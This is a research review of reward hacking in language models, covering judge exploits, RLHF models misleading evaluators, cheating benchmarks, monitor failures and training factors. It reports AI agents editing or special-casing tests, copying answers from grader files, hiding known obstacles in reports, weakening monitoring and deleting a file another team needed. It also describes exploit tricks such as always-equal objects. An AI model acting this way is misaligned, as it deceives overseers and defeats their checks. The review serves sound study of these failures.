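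Some judges accept answers with no content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote one fixed response and submitted it to every question. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks that Yin and colleagues used to compare verifiers with reward models. The researchers designed the response to confuse the judge, so the result shows that such an exploit exists, but not that training would find it.

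*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports a case where training found a flaw in a model judge. The judge compared a model's answer with a reference answer, which leaves much less room for taste than judging creative writing. During one run, the model in training collapsed into writing only short openings such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct. In follow-up tests, several well-known models acting as judges sometimes accepted a lone colon. A rule that compares strings would have rejected the colon every time, but it would also have rejected some correct answers in an unexpected format.

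### Convincing people of wrong answers and wrong programs

In all these cases the medium was prose. Separating the effect of the medium from the effect of the checker requires studying prose and code under similar kinds of reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this.

In the question-answering task, the model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, then had to choose one answer and argue for it. The programming task used contest-style problems from APPS, with an average of 34 unit tests each. The trustworthy results used for comparison came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit for the questions, and from the full set of tests for the programs.

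Wen and colleagues used three stand-ins for human judgement during training, because having people give the rewards would have cost too much. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and another on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people check code. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This rule predicted people's verdicts better than the full test suite did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.49) and almost as well as another person's verdicts did (0.63).

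Real people then judged each model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. The judges earned more for correct verdicts. The false-pass rate here is the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

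| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, ChatbotArena reward model | Programs, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-pass rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

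The decline was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the evaluators making more errors after training, depending on the case. It wasn't due to laziness, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of 0.049.

The trained question-answering models argued better for wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with selected quotations or made-up statistics. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a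 list.

In one pair of programs, the version from before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but had a visible error and failed an evaluator's first test. The version from after training passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote and got the better verdict.

In this experiment, the false-pass rate grew about as much for natural-language answers as for code, by factors of about 1.6 and 1.5 on the questions and 1.6 on the programs. The tasks differed in their starting models, evaluators and time limits, so the close match is partly luck.

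Wen and colleagues briefly report a control that is more informative about the checker, in which they trained models on the true reward. For programming, this means the full set of tests. Those models got better at the task, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. For the programs, both rewards came from running the code and differed only in how thorough the tests were.

This also complicates the division between executable checks and judgement. The programming reward was an executable check, deliberately made as shallow as a hurried person's. The people who measured the result could also run the programs, but this helped only as far as they thought of the right tests. All the exploited rewards covered too little of what mattered.

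The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and gave evaluators only minutes. Evaluators with more time, or with a language model to help them, might be harder to mislead, but current models can presumably also argue better. The effect today could therefore be larger or smaller than these figures.

### A judge that uses the page

The Qwen Team had a similar problem with web pages. A page can run without errors and still be ugly or have a menu that doesn't open, so unit tests miss much of what a user wants. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team first built a model judge that checks a page's source code and screenshots against a checklist. The checklist averages 25.9 items, including function, content, appearance, layout and ease of use.

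On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing pairs of pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. That is poor even if ties count as a third verdict, which would put chance at about a third. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides these errors when ranking models. Training doesn't average them out in the same way, because it rewards individual attempts, and a model can learn any pattern the errors share.

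When these static judges scored the pages, the models learned to write longer and longer code for styling and behaviour, and their scores rose. A screenshot shows only one state of a page, so the judges have to guess from the code whether a form rejects a bad email address or an animation plays. Long, elaborate code presumably scored higher because it looked as if it did more.

The team then built a judge that operates the page. A planning model reads a description of the page's elements and lists all the actions to take, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. Software carries out the actions in a real browser and records the result. A judge model then scores frames from the recording against the checklist. Planning every action in advance is less flexible than letting an agent explore, but it costs less to run, and one wrong step doesn't disrupt the steps after it.

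With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks rose higher than under either static judge. The team attributes this to basing the reward on what the page does instead of on its source code. That explanation is slightly too simple, because the new judge also receives the source code. The team presents training curves as evidence but doesn't count how many pages gamed each judge. The team also used the judge separately to select the best of four attempts, then trained an intermediate model on the selected attempts, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

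Both rewards came from a model's judgement of a web page, but the judge had different evidence for each. Neither the medium nor the presence of judgement therefore explains the difference in reward hacking. The result fits poorly with the checkability explanation, because running the output made the reward harder to exploit in this case.

### The report that no test reads

A coding agent usually produces a code change and a message to the user about it. Suppose an agent repairs a median function but can't run the project's tests because a data file is missing. The test suite can check the repair but not the message, so an agent that writes "all tests pass" gets the same reward as one that mentions the missing file.

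Test-based training still affects the message, because the update reinforces every token of an attempt that passed, including its cheerful summary, and the reward doesn't favour a summary that admits a gap. If a person or a model also judges the conversation, they may prefer a confident report to an honest one, as happened with the confident arguments in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Training on either reward could teach a model to overstate its work.

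OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that kept the agent from doing part of its job. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention a blocker, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary that they were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If an agent had never noticed the missing file, so that the obstacle was not "known" to it, the omission would only have been a mistake.

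These results do not establish a cause, because they compare finished models that may differ in their training text, their rewards and much else. No pair of training runs isolates the effect of a reward. According to a headline in The New Stack, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, rightly observes that the headline gives a rate without a cause and leaves out what the comparison is with.

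OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. So the models can often report an obstacle when the instructions call for it, much as the models in the retrieval studies mostly stopped looking up fixes once a rule forbade it. This narrows the possible explanations slightly, but how the default arose is still unknown.

A model's report can also contain false claims, not just omissions. Forkast relays a case from OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.6, in which the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when its script had only assigned the known target value. This is ordinary special-casing, which anyone can expose by running the script with a changed input, but exposing the false claim in the draft requires comparing it with the script.

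Such cases also occur in everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one, an agent was converting a set of tests, couldn't get one of them to work, and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted. Severe overselling of this sort, meaning blatant or with serious consequences, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Severe cases of agents weakening a review or monitoring process without permission appeared in 1.9% and 0.0% respectively.

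### Counting without a stricter check

Researchers could count cheating in the coding experiments because they had a second, stricter check that the model hadn't been trained against, such as Helff and colleagues' test with renamed trains.

For most judged answers, the second check is only another judgement. Selena Zhang used a language model with a rubric, which Claude drafted and people revised, to decide which sessions involved overselling. If such a judge catches a share r of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent sessions, an observed rate o corresponds to a true rate of

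$$p=\frac{o-f}{r-f}$$

If the observed rate o is 1.8%, a judge that catches half of the real cases and never flags an innocent session implies a true rate of 3.6%. A judge that catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions implies a true rate of 0.9%. Transluce worked hardest on avoiding false flags in severe cases, which is sensible when the behaviour is this rare. However, nobody has correct labels for all 8,600 sessions.

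The same difficulty affects claims to have reduced reward hacking. Jia and colleagues say that their comparison-based judge resists reward hacking better than an ordinary reward model, and they support this with a graph of scores that another reward model gave during training. If that model and the judge used in training both reward the same empty flourish, the scores will rise as answers use it more, even if the answers are no better.

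To check whether a human or model judge has been fooled, researchers choose tasks with a known answer that the judge can't see. Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one model's scores as correct, while Wen and colleagues picked two tasks where careful readers or a long list of tests had already established the answer. Both approaches therefore measure judgement where people need it least. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activations. The detector they used had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models, which had become misleading by accident.

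Some exploits of a judge produce features that are easy to measure. OpenAI could search its models' answers for mentions of goblins, and the Qwen Team could plot the length of the code. A persuasive wrong argument has no such feature, and a reviewer who samples a few answers by hand may be persuaded too.

Some cases would remain unclear even with perfect information about the facts. A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery has recorded a real preference. Whether the flattering answer counts as a false pass depends on whether the developer wanted answers that please users at the time or answers that users would still endorse later. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test that distinguished the two.

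## What predicts cheating: access to the checker, difficulty, ambiguity and training

One model's cheating rate can range from about 1% to more than 85% across tasks that all have executable checks, so the presence of such checks can't explain the variation. Several experiments have varied what the model can see, what the instructions allow, how hard the task is and how the model was trained. Nearly all of them test finished models, so they show when models cheat but provide only indirect evidence of how they learned to.

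### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that cannot be passed honestly, which removes the usual need to judge what a program was for. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test. A model can pass only by departing from the description or interfering with the tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

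The researchers used 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected value. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the developer's fix or the unchanged code passed. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received feedback on failures. The instructions told them to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests.

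GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, returned objects that compare as equal to everything, and wrote functions that keep track of earlier calls. Such a function can pass two contradictory tests by returning one answer on the first call and another on the second.

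Some of these cheats look fairly innocent. In a task from the library scikit-learn, the altered test wrongly required a copied setting to be a different object from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the line back and explained why the test made no sense. This broke an explicit instruction, but the resulting test was correct. Gabor and colleagues object that without such an instruction, correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want. *ImpossibleBench* therefore measures whether a model will break a rule to pass, which does not always defeat the purpose of the task.

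### What the model can see and change

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on the original tasks. This restriction reduced cheating especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it didn't stop special-casing or the equality trick.

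The result for hidden tests follows partly from the experiment's design, because a model that can't see the false claim about 7 has no reason to write a function that agrees with it. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, but the experiment can't show whether the models became less inclined to do so.

METR found a larger contrast when it evaluated an early version of o3. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR offers three possible reasons, which this comparison can't separate. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The two collections also used different scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

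HCAST scores also stop at 1, while a successful cheat on RE-Bench could produce a score far above anything honest work would achieve. The detection methods differed too. On RE-Bench, METR inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and together they found five cheats. Looking for high scores missed two of them, and the language model missed one. But even if the HCAST monitor caught only half of o3's cheats, o3's cheating rate on RE-Bench would still be about 22 times its rate on HCAST, so differences in detection alone probably don't explain the gap.

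Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, changed the environment while keeping the tasks the same. The tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program, could all be solved honestly. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the answers, and rule-based checks searched the record of each run for signs of cheating. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found an index file meant for the grader and copied the identifiers in two steps, instead of the roughly eight an honest solution takes. When o3 couldn't access the file, it solved the task honestly.

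The hardened environment restricted access to such files, protected the grading scripts, verified each step and randomised intermediate outputs. Across 13 models, the share of runs with cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models had mostly not needed the shortcuts. The comparison's main weakness is that the rules cover only known kinds of exploit, so they might miss a new way around the hardened environment.

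Thaman also found that when tasks formed a chain, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first one that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. This seems to conflict with METR's first reason, which suggests that a visible scorer encourages cheating. Both could be true, because a visible scorer shows a model how to cheat but also lets it confirm that its honest solution works, which it can't do when the check is hidden. However, longer chains also involve more work and more chances to cheat, so the hidden data may not be the cause.

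A model's beliefs about the checker can affect whether it cheats, even when it can't change the checker. In a 2026 experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing their appearance. The automatic test for both requirements was temporarily off. In one run, the model decided to submit a faster version that drew the charts differently. Researchers restarted this run many times from just before that decision. Telling the model that the test was back on eliminated the cheating, while telling it that the test was still off had at most a minor effect. This is unusually clean causal evidence, but it concerns one decision in one run, and the model had cheated this way in only 2 of 77 runs.

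### Instructions and examples

The instructions affected cheating more than almost anything else in *ImpossibleBench*. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which prohibited modifying the tests, on the conflicting contest problems. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and the next left out the instruction to pass them. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor the code to it. Cheating then fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, with no significant change in their scores on the original problems. The effect was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

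The strictest prompt combines a prohibition with permission to stop, so the comparison doesn't show which one worked. A separate test suggests that permission matters. When the researchers let agents end a SWE-bench task by asking for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

METR added different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. A prohibition may work better when the model also has an acceptable way to give up, but the two experiments differed in their tasks as well as their prompts.

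Stricter instructions can also increase cheating in some models. In the security challenges that Kouremetis and colleagues ran, the strictest prompt reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but the share rose for four of the 22 models. Some of those increases may be chance, because each model made only 23 attempts under each prompt.

A developer has to know about a particular exploit to forbid it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) reduced cheating in all but one of the models they tested by naming the exploit to avoid. They expect weaker results where nobody knows which exploit to name. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes how to test this by planting exploits in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a script can detect their use, and comparing prompts that give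 the model different amounts of information about them.

Other agents' behaviour can influence an agent much as instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

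An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a method and also sees evidence suggesting that the method is allowed. Vaid separated the two effects by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected", so approval can't be the whole explanation. On a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The high starting rate may partly reflect the instructions, since an agent told that passing the visible tests is enough could reasonably take that literally.

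### Problems with several right answers

Gabor and colleagues separated ambiguous from unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, which contains 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. They called a problem ambiguous if its tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. In one such problem, the task is to find any pair of numbers A and M that satisfies a condition for a given N. When N is 1, every pair with M = 1 is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1).

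The agents could see most of the tests and edit the test files. The table gives the share of problems on which each agent hardcoded expected answers.

| Agent | Unambiguous (145 problems) | Ambiguous (9 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The percentages in the last column represent four, three and two problems. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's four out of nine runs from about 14% to 79%, while the interval for its single case among the 145 other problems stays below 4%. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

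Some of the ambiguous problems are nearly impossible to pass honestly, which may explain much of the difference. A model can read the problem about A and M correctly, write a correct program and still fail, because the description gives no reason to choose 20250126. On other ambiguous problems the expected answer follows an obvious rule, and each agent solved one or two of the nine honestly. A problem with many valid answers would give a model no extra reason to cheat if its tests accepted all of them. Some of the hardcoding is hard to call reward hacking, because a line that returns (20250126, 1) when N is 1 passes the test with a correct answer.

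With a similar set of tools, GPT-5 cheated around 0% of the time on impossible contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 around 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode an arbitrary correct answer than a wrong one. The instructions are at least as plausible an explanation, because those low rates come from the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench*, and GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time on similar problems under looser prompts.

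### Harder tasks

If models cheat because honest work is unlikely to succeed, they should cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman tested this with a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard versions had more data, misleading files, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions.

| Model | Standard | Hard |
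|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

If each model were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all 13 going up would be 1 in 8,192. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the models faced the same tasks and a quirk in one hard version could have affected them all.

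Successful honest runs also took longer on the hard versions, with a median of 23 tool calls compared with 12 on the standard version. That gave the models 1.9 times as many chances to do something the rules would flag. For the five models that cheated most, the rates rose by factors of 1.6 to 1.9, so the longer runs could account for the whole increase. They can't account for all of the increase in DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, whose rates rose by factors of 6.5 and 4.6, though from very few cases.

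In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues independently built a similar test with altered contest problems, and the easy problems had one of the highest average cheating rates among their eight settings.

The two-strategy model helps explain the conflict. It predicts that cheating spreads according to b − a, the pass rate of cheating minus that of honest work. In Thaman's hard versions, a falls while b stays about the same, so the difference grows. On an impossible task, a is zero however easy the original was, so added difficulty can only lower b. Zhong and colleagues suggest why it might: a model may need to understand a large program even to cheat its tests. The two experiments therefore changed different terms, and the two-strategy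 model fits both. But it describes training, so applying it here assumes that models still respond to the same difference once training is finished.

Another experiment with DeepSeek v4 Pro changed the reward for honest work without changing the difficulty. Six tests, including the wrong one about 7, checked the prime-number function the model wrote. When the submission script gave credit only for passing all six, the model hardcoded the wrong answer more often than when five passes earned five sixths of the credit. This held with and without an explicit rule against hardcoding.

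### Before and after reinforcement learning

Thaman also compared two models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned only through reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

The sample was small, with 40 task instances and 35 chains per model. Thaman treats each step of an instance as a separate observation, although steps in the same instance are related, so the true intervals are probably wider. The rates for each kind of task are also hard to reconcile with the sample. Ten instances of six steps give 60 observations for each of the four kinds, so a single cheat would produce a rate of 1.7%, but the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8% for every kind. These can't be simple shares of the runs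 described, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

A larger problem for the interpretation is that the two models were trained differently after the base model. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also lacked the supervised examples that teach a model to do what users ask. Either difference could have caused the gap, so Thaman calls the result an association. The other developers' models show a similar pattern, with the cheating rate of OpenAI's models rising from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning each model received, so ranking models by it relies partly on judgement. The two Claude 4.5 models never cheated on the standard tasks, so whatever reinforcement learning they had did not make them cheat there.

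Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Three of their eight settings involved coding or using a command line. In the others, the model could cheat by, for example, sharing a customer-rating link only with satisfied customers, hiding an email that recommended a rival assistant, or recording an invalid sale to meet a quota. All four models cheated more after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for an Olmo model that had already learned from the reasoning of other trained models.

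Cheating rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the rise may have been larger in coding because much of the training took place in coding environments. Ability is a confounder, since some of the earlier models got stuck in the command-line task before they could cheat. The averages also don't show where training added more cheating in percentage points, because they are relative to the starting rates. For example, a rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase but adds 15 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 71.5% is a 43% increase but adds 21.5 points.

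For one of the pairs, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the increase was 56%, whereas in Thaman's results, R1-Zero cheated about 23 times as often as V3. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was also trained on preferences for helpfulness and safety, which may have suppressed some cheating. The difference may instead come from the tasks.

More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect. All six models tested at low and high reasoning settings cheated more at the high one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with it. The researchers had no access to the leading models' training records, so they couldn't tell whether a model had generalised from cheats that earned reward or had acquired a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

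### Rates in late 2026, and why they can't be ranked together

The security company Gray Swan tests new models on the same private tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% each for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

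Because the models faced the same scenarios, differences this large are evidence of how the models behave in those scenarios. They don't show what causes the behavior, because the developers use different training data, rewards and safety training. Averages also hide how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 gets 4%, and so does one that cheats in 4% of the runs of every scenario. Keeping the tasks private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the instructions were clear.

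It would be a mistake to put these rates in one ranking with those from other benchmarks. GPT-5 alone covers almost the whole range:

| Source | Tasks and conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Contest problems, contradictory tests, loose instructions | over 85% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench tasks, one wrong test, strict instructions | 76% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Ambiguous contest problems | 44.4% |
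| Gabor and colleagues, citing a later METR study | RE-Bench and HCAST | 2.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Contest problems, contradictory tests, strict instructions | 1% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Unambiguous contest problems | 0.7% |

Leaving aside false alarms, a measured rate is roughly the product of three quantities:

$$\text{measured rate}\approx s\times u\times r$$

Here s is the share of tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat, u is the share of those opportunities that the model uses, and r is the share of its cheats that the researchers detect. Suppose every task in one benchmark offers an opportunity, a model uses 10% of them, and a monitor detects half of its cheats. The measured rate is 5%. In another benchmark, a tenth of the tasks offer an opportunity, a second model uses 60% of them, and the monitor detects 90% of its cheats. The measured rate is 5.4%, although the second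 model is six times as likely to cheat when it has the opportunity.

Zhong and colleagues gave language-model monitors known examples of cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of those on contest problems but only 42% to 65% of those on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from using outdated names for its database settings, but a test had been altered to require that the outdated name take priority. The model followed the test and described the change as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

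Definitions of reward hacking also differ. On the unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, Claude Code hardcoded answers 2.1% of the time, but another 20.7% of its solutions were heuristics, such as searching thoroughly for small inputs and printing 0 for all larger ones. Gabor and colleagues call these misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate to about 23%. Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a checker. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

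The cheating rate can also depend on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only successful ones. With no rule against cheating, Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 33.0% of all attempts and 37.1% of successful ones. They contrast the 37.1% with NIST's 0.3% for Cybench, another security benchmark, but NIST's figure is a share of all logs.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned in their visible reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and most developers show only part of the reasoning or none of it. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved more when its developers suppressed its tendency to mention being tested. A low cheating rate on a benchmark may therefore understate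 how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

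## Does checkability explain where reward hacking appears?

Whether the evidence so far counts against the checkability explanation depends on what exactly the explanation claims. Written out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. Tasks with executable checks receive more reinforcement learning than other tasks.
2. Every practical check has false passes.
3. Training finds the false passes and makes them more common.
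4. So reward hacking appears where the executable checks are.

The claim about false passes is well supported, since audits of contest problems, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym all found wrong programs that passed. The claim that training finds them holds for only some gaps in the tests. Replacing `run_tests()` became routine with training, but the assorted bugs that weak tests let through in Zhang's experiment did not become more common. The claim about the amount of training has the least published evidence, because the companies with the strongest models rarely disclose how they divide their training between kinds of reward.

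### What developers disclose about their training

Reports on smaller and more open models give some figures on the mix of training prompts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, describes two sets of about 260,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, mostly from public collections built for RLVR. Code makes up 22% of each set. Instruction following, which here means obeying format rules that a script can check, makes up 19% of one set and 21% of the other. Multiple-choice questions make up 9% and 4%, respectively. Most of the rest is mathematics, reasoning and the use of software tools.

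*Olmo 3* (2025) lists roughly 100,000 training samples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Only the chat answers go to a model judge, which scores them from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also mixes mathematics, code and general tasks. It rewards mathematics answers for being correct and code for the share of tests it passes.

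Most of the prompts in these models have a fixed check. But prompt counts are a poor measure of training, because a developer can use one prompt many times and an agent's attempt can be hundreds of times longer than a chat reply. DeepSeek's step counts are better evidence. The company used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained against fixed checks for 10,400 steps. However, DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because it feared reward hacking. So executable checks get more training partly because hacking had already appeared elsewhere.

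The figures also raise a difficulty for the checkability explanation. If 78% of Mellum2's prompts aren't code and most of those also have a fixed check, the explanation predicts reward hacking in mathematics and formatting as well as in programming. A model can get a right number from bad reasoning, but its answer can't easily interfere with a script that compares it with a reference. A program runs during the check, so it can end the test process early or return an object that compares as equal to everything. Code may therefore differ from other checkable tasks because the output can act on its own checker. That possibility depends on running the code, so it is close to the checkability explanation, but a developer can remove much of it by isolating the test harness, without making code any less checkable.

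### Why cheap checks could matter so much

Long training can find very rare cheats, which strengthens the case that checkability explains where reward hacking appears. Suppose a model would try a certain cheat once in a million attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. If nothing else changed, the cheat would appear about five times in that run, with a chance of over 99% that it appeared at least once. In a run of 400 steps of the same size, that chance is about 19%. A developer who trusts the tests and keeps training will therefore probably run into even their rarest flaws, while one who stops early because a judge is unreliable may never see the judge's rarest flaws.

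GRPO also gives rare successes an unusually strong push. Suppose that a problem is so hard that all 16 attempts at it fail except for one that cheats. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the advantage of the cheating attempt is

$$A=\frac{1-1/16}{\sqrt{(1/16)(15/16)}}\approx 3.9$$

When 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each gets only about 1.7. Developers also tend to select hard problems. *ZGCM-1* removed problems that its starting model already solved frequently, to concentrate training on those the model could still learn from. This is sensible, but a cheat also gains most on problems with a low honest pass rate.

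Test suites also tend to repeat the same mistakes, which makes those mistakes easier for a model to learn to exploit. A human rater may approve a wrong answer one day and reject it the next, which gives a model little to learn from. The comparison of four models before and after reinforcement learning is consistent with this, since cheating rose more, in relative terms, in the coding settings than in the others.

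All of this makes it likely that cheap checks contribute to reward hacking. Three objections concern how much they explain.

### A cause that doesn't vary

GPT-5 cheated on under 1% of one set of contest problems and over 85% of another. A machine could check both sets by running code, so checkability can't explain the difference. Access to the tests, the problems' difficulty and the instructions explain it much better.

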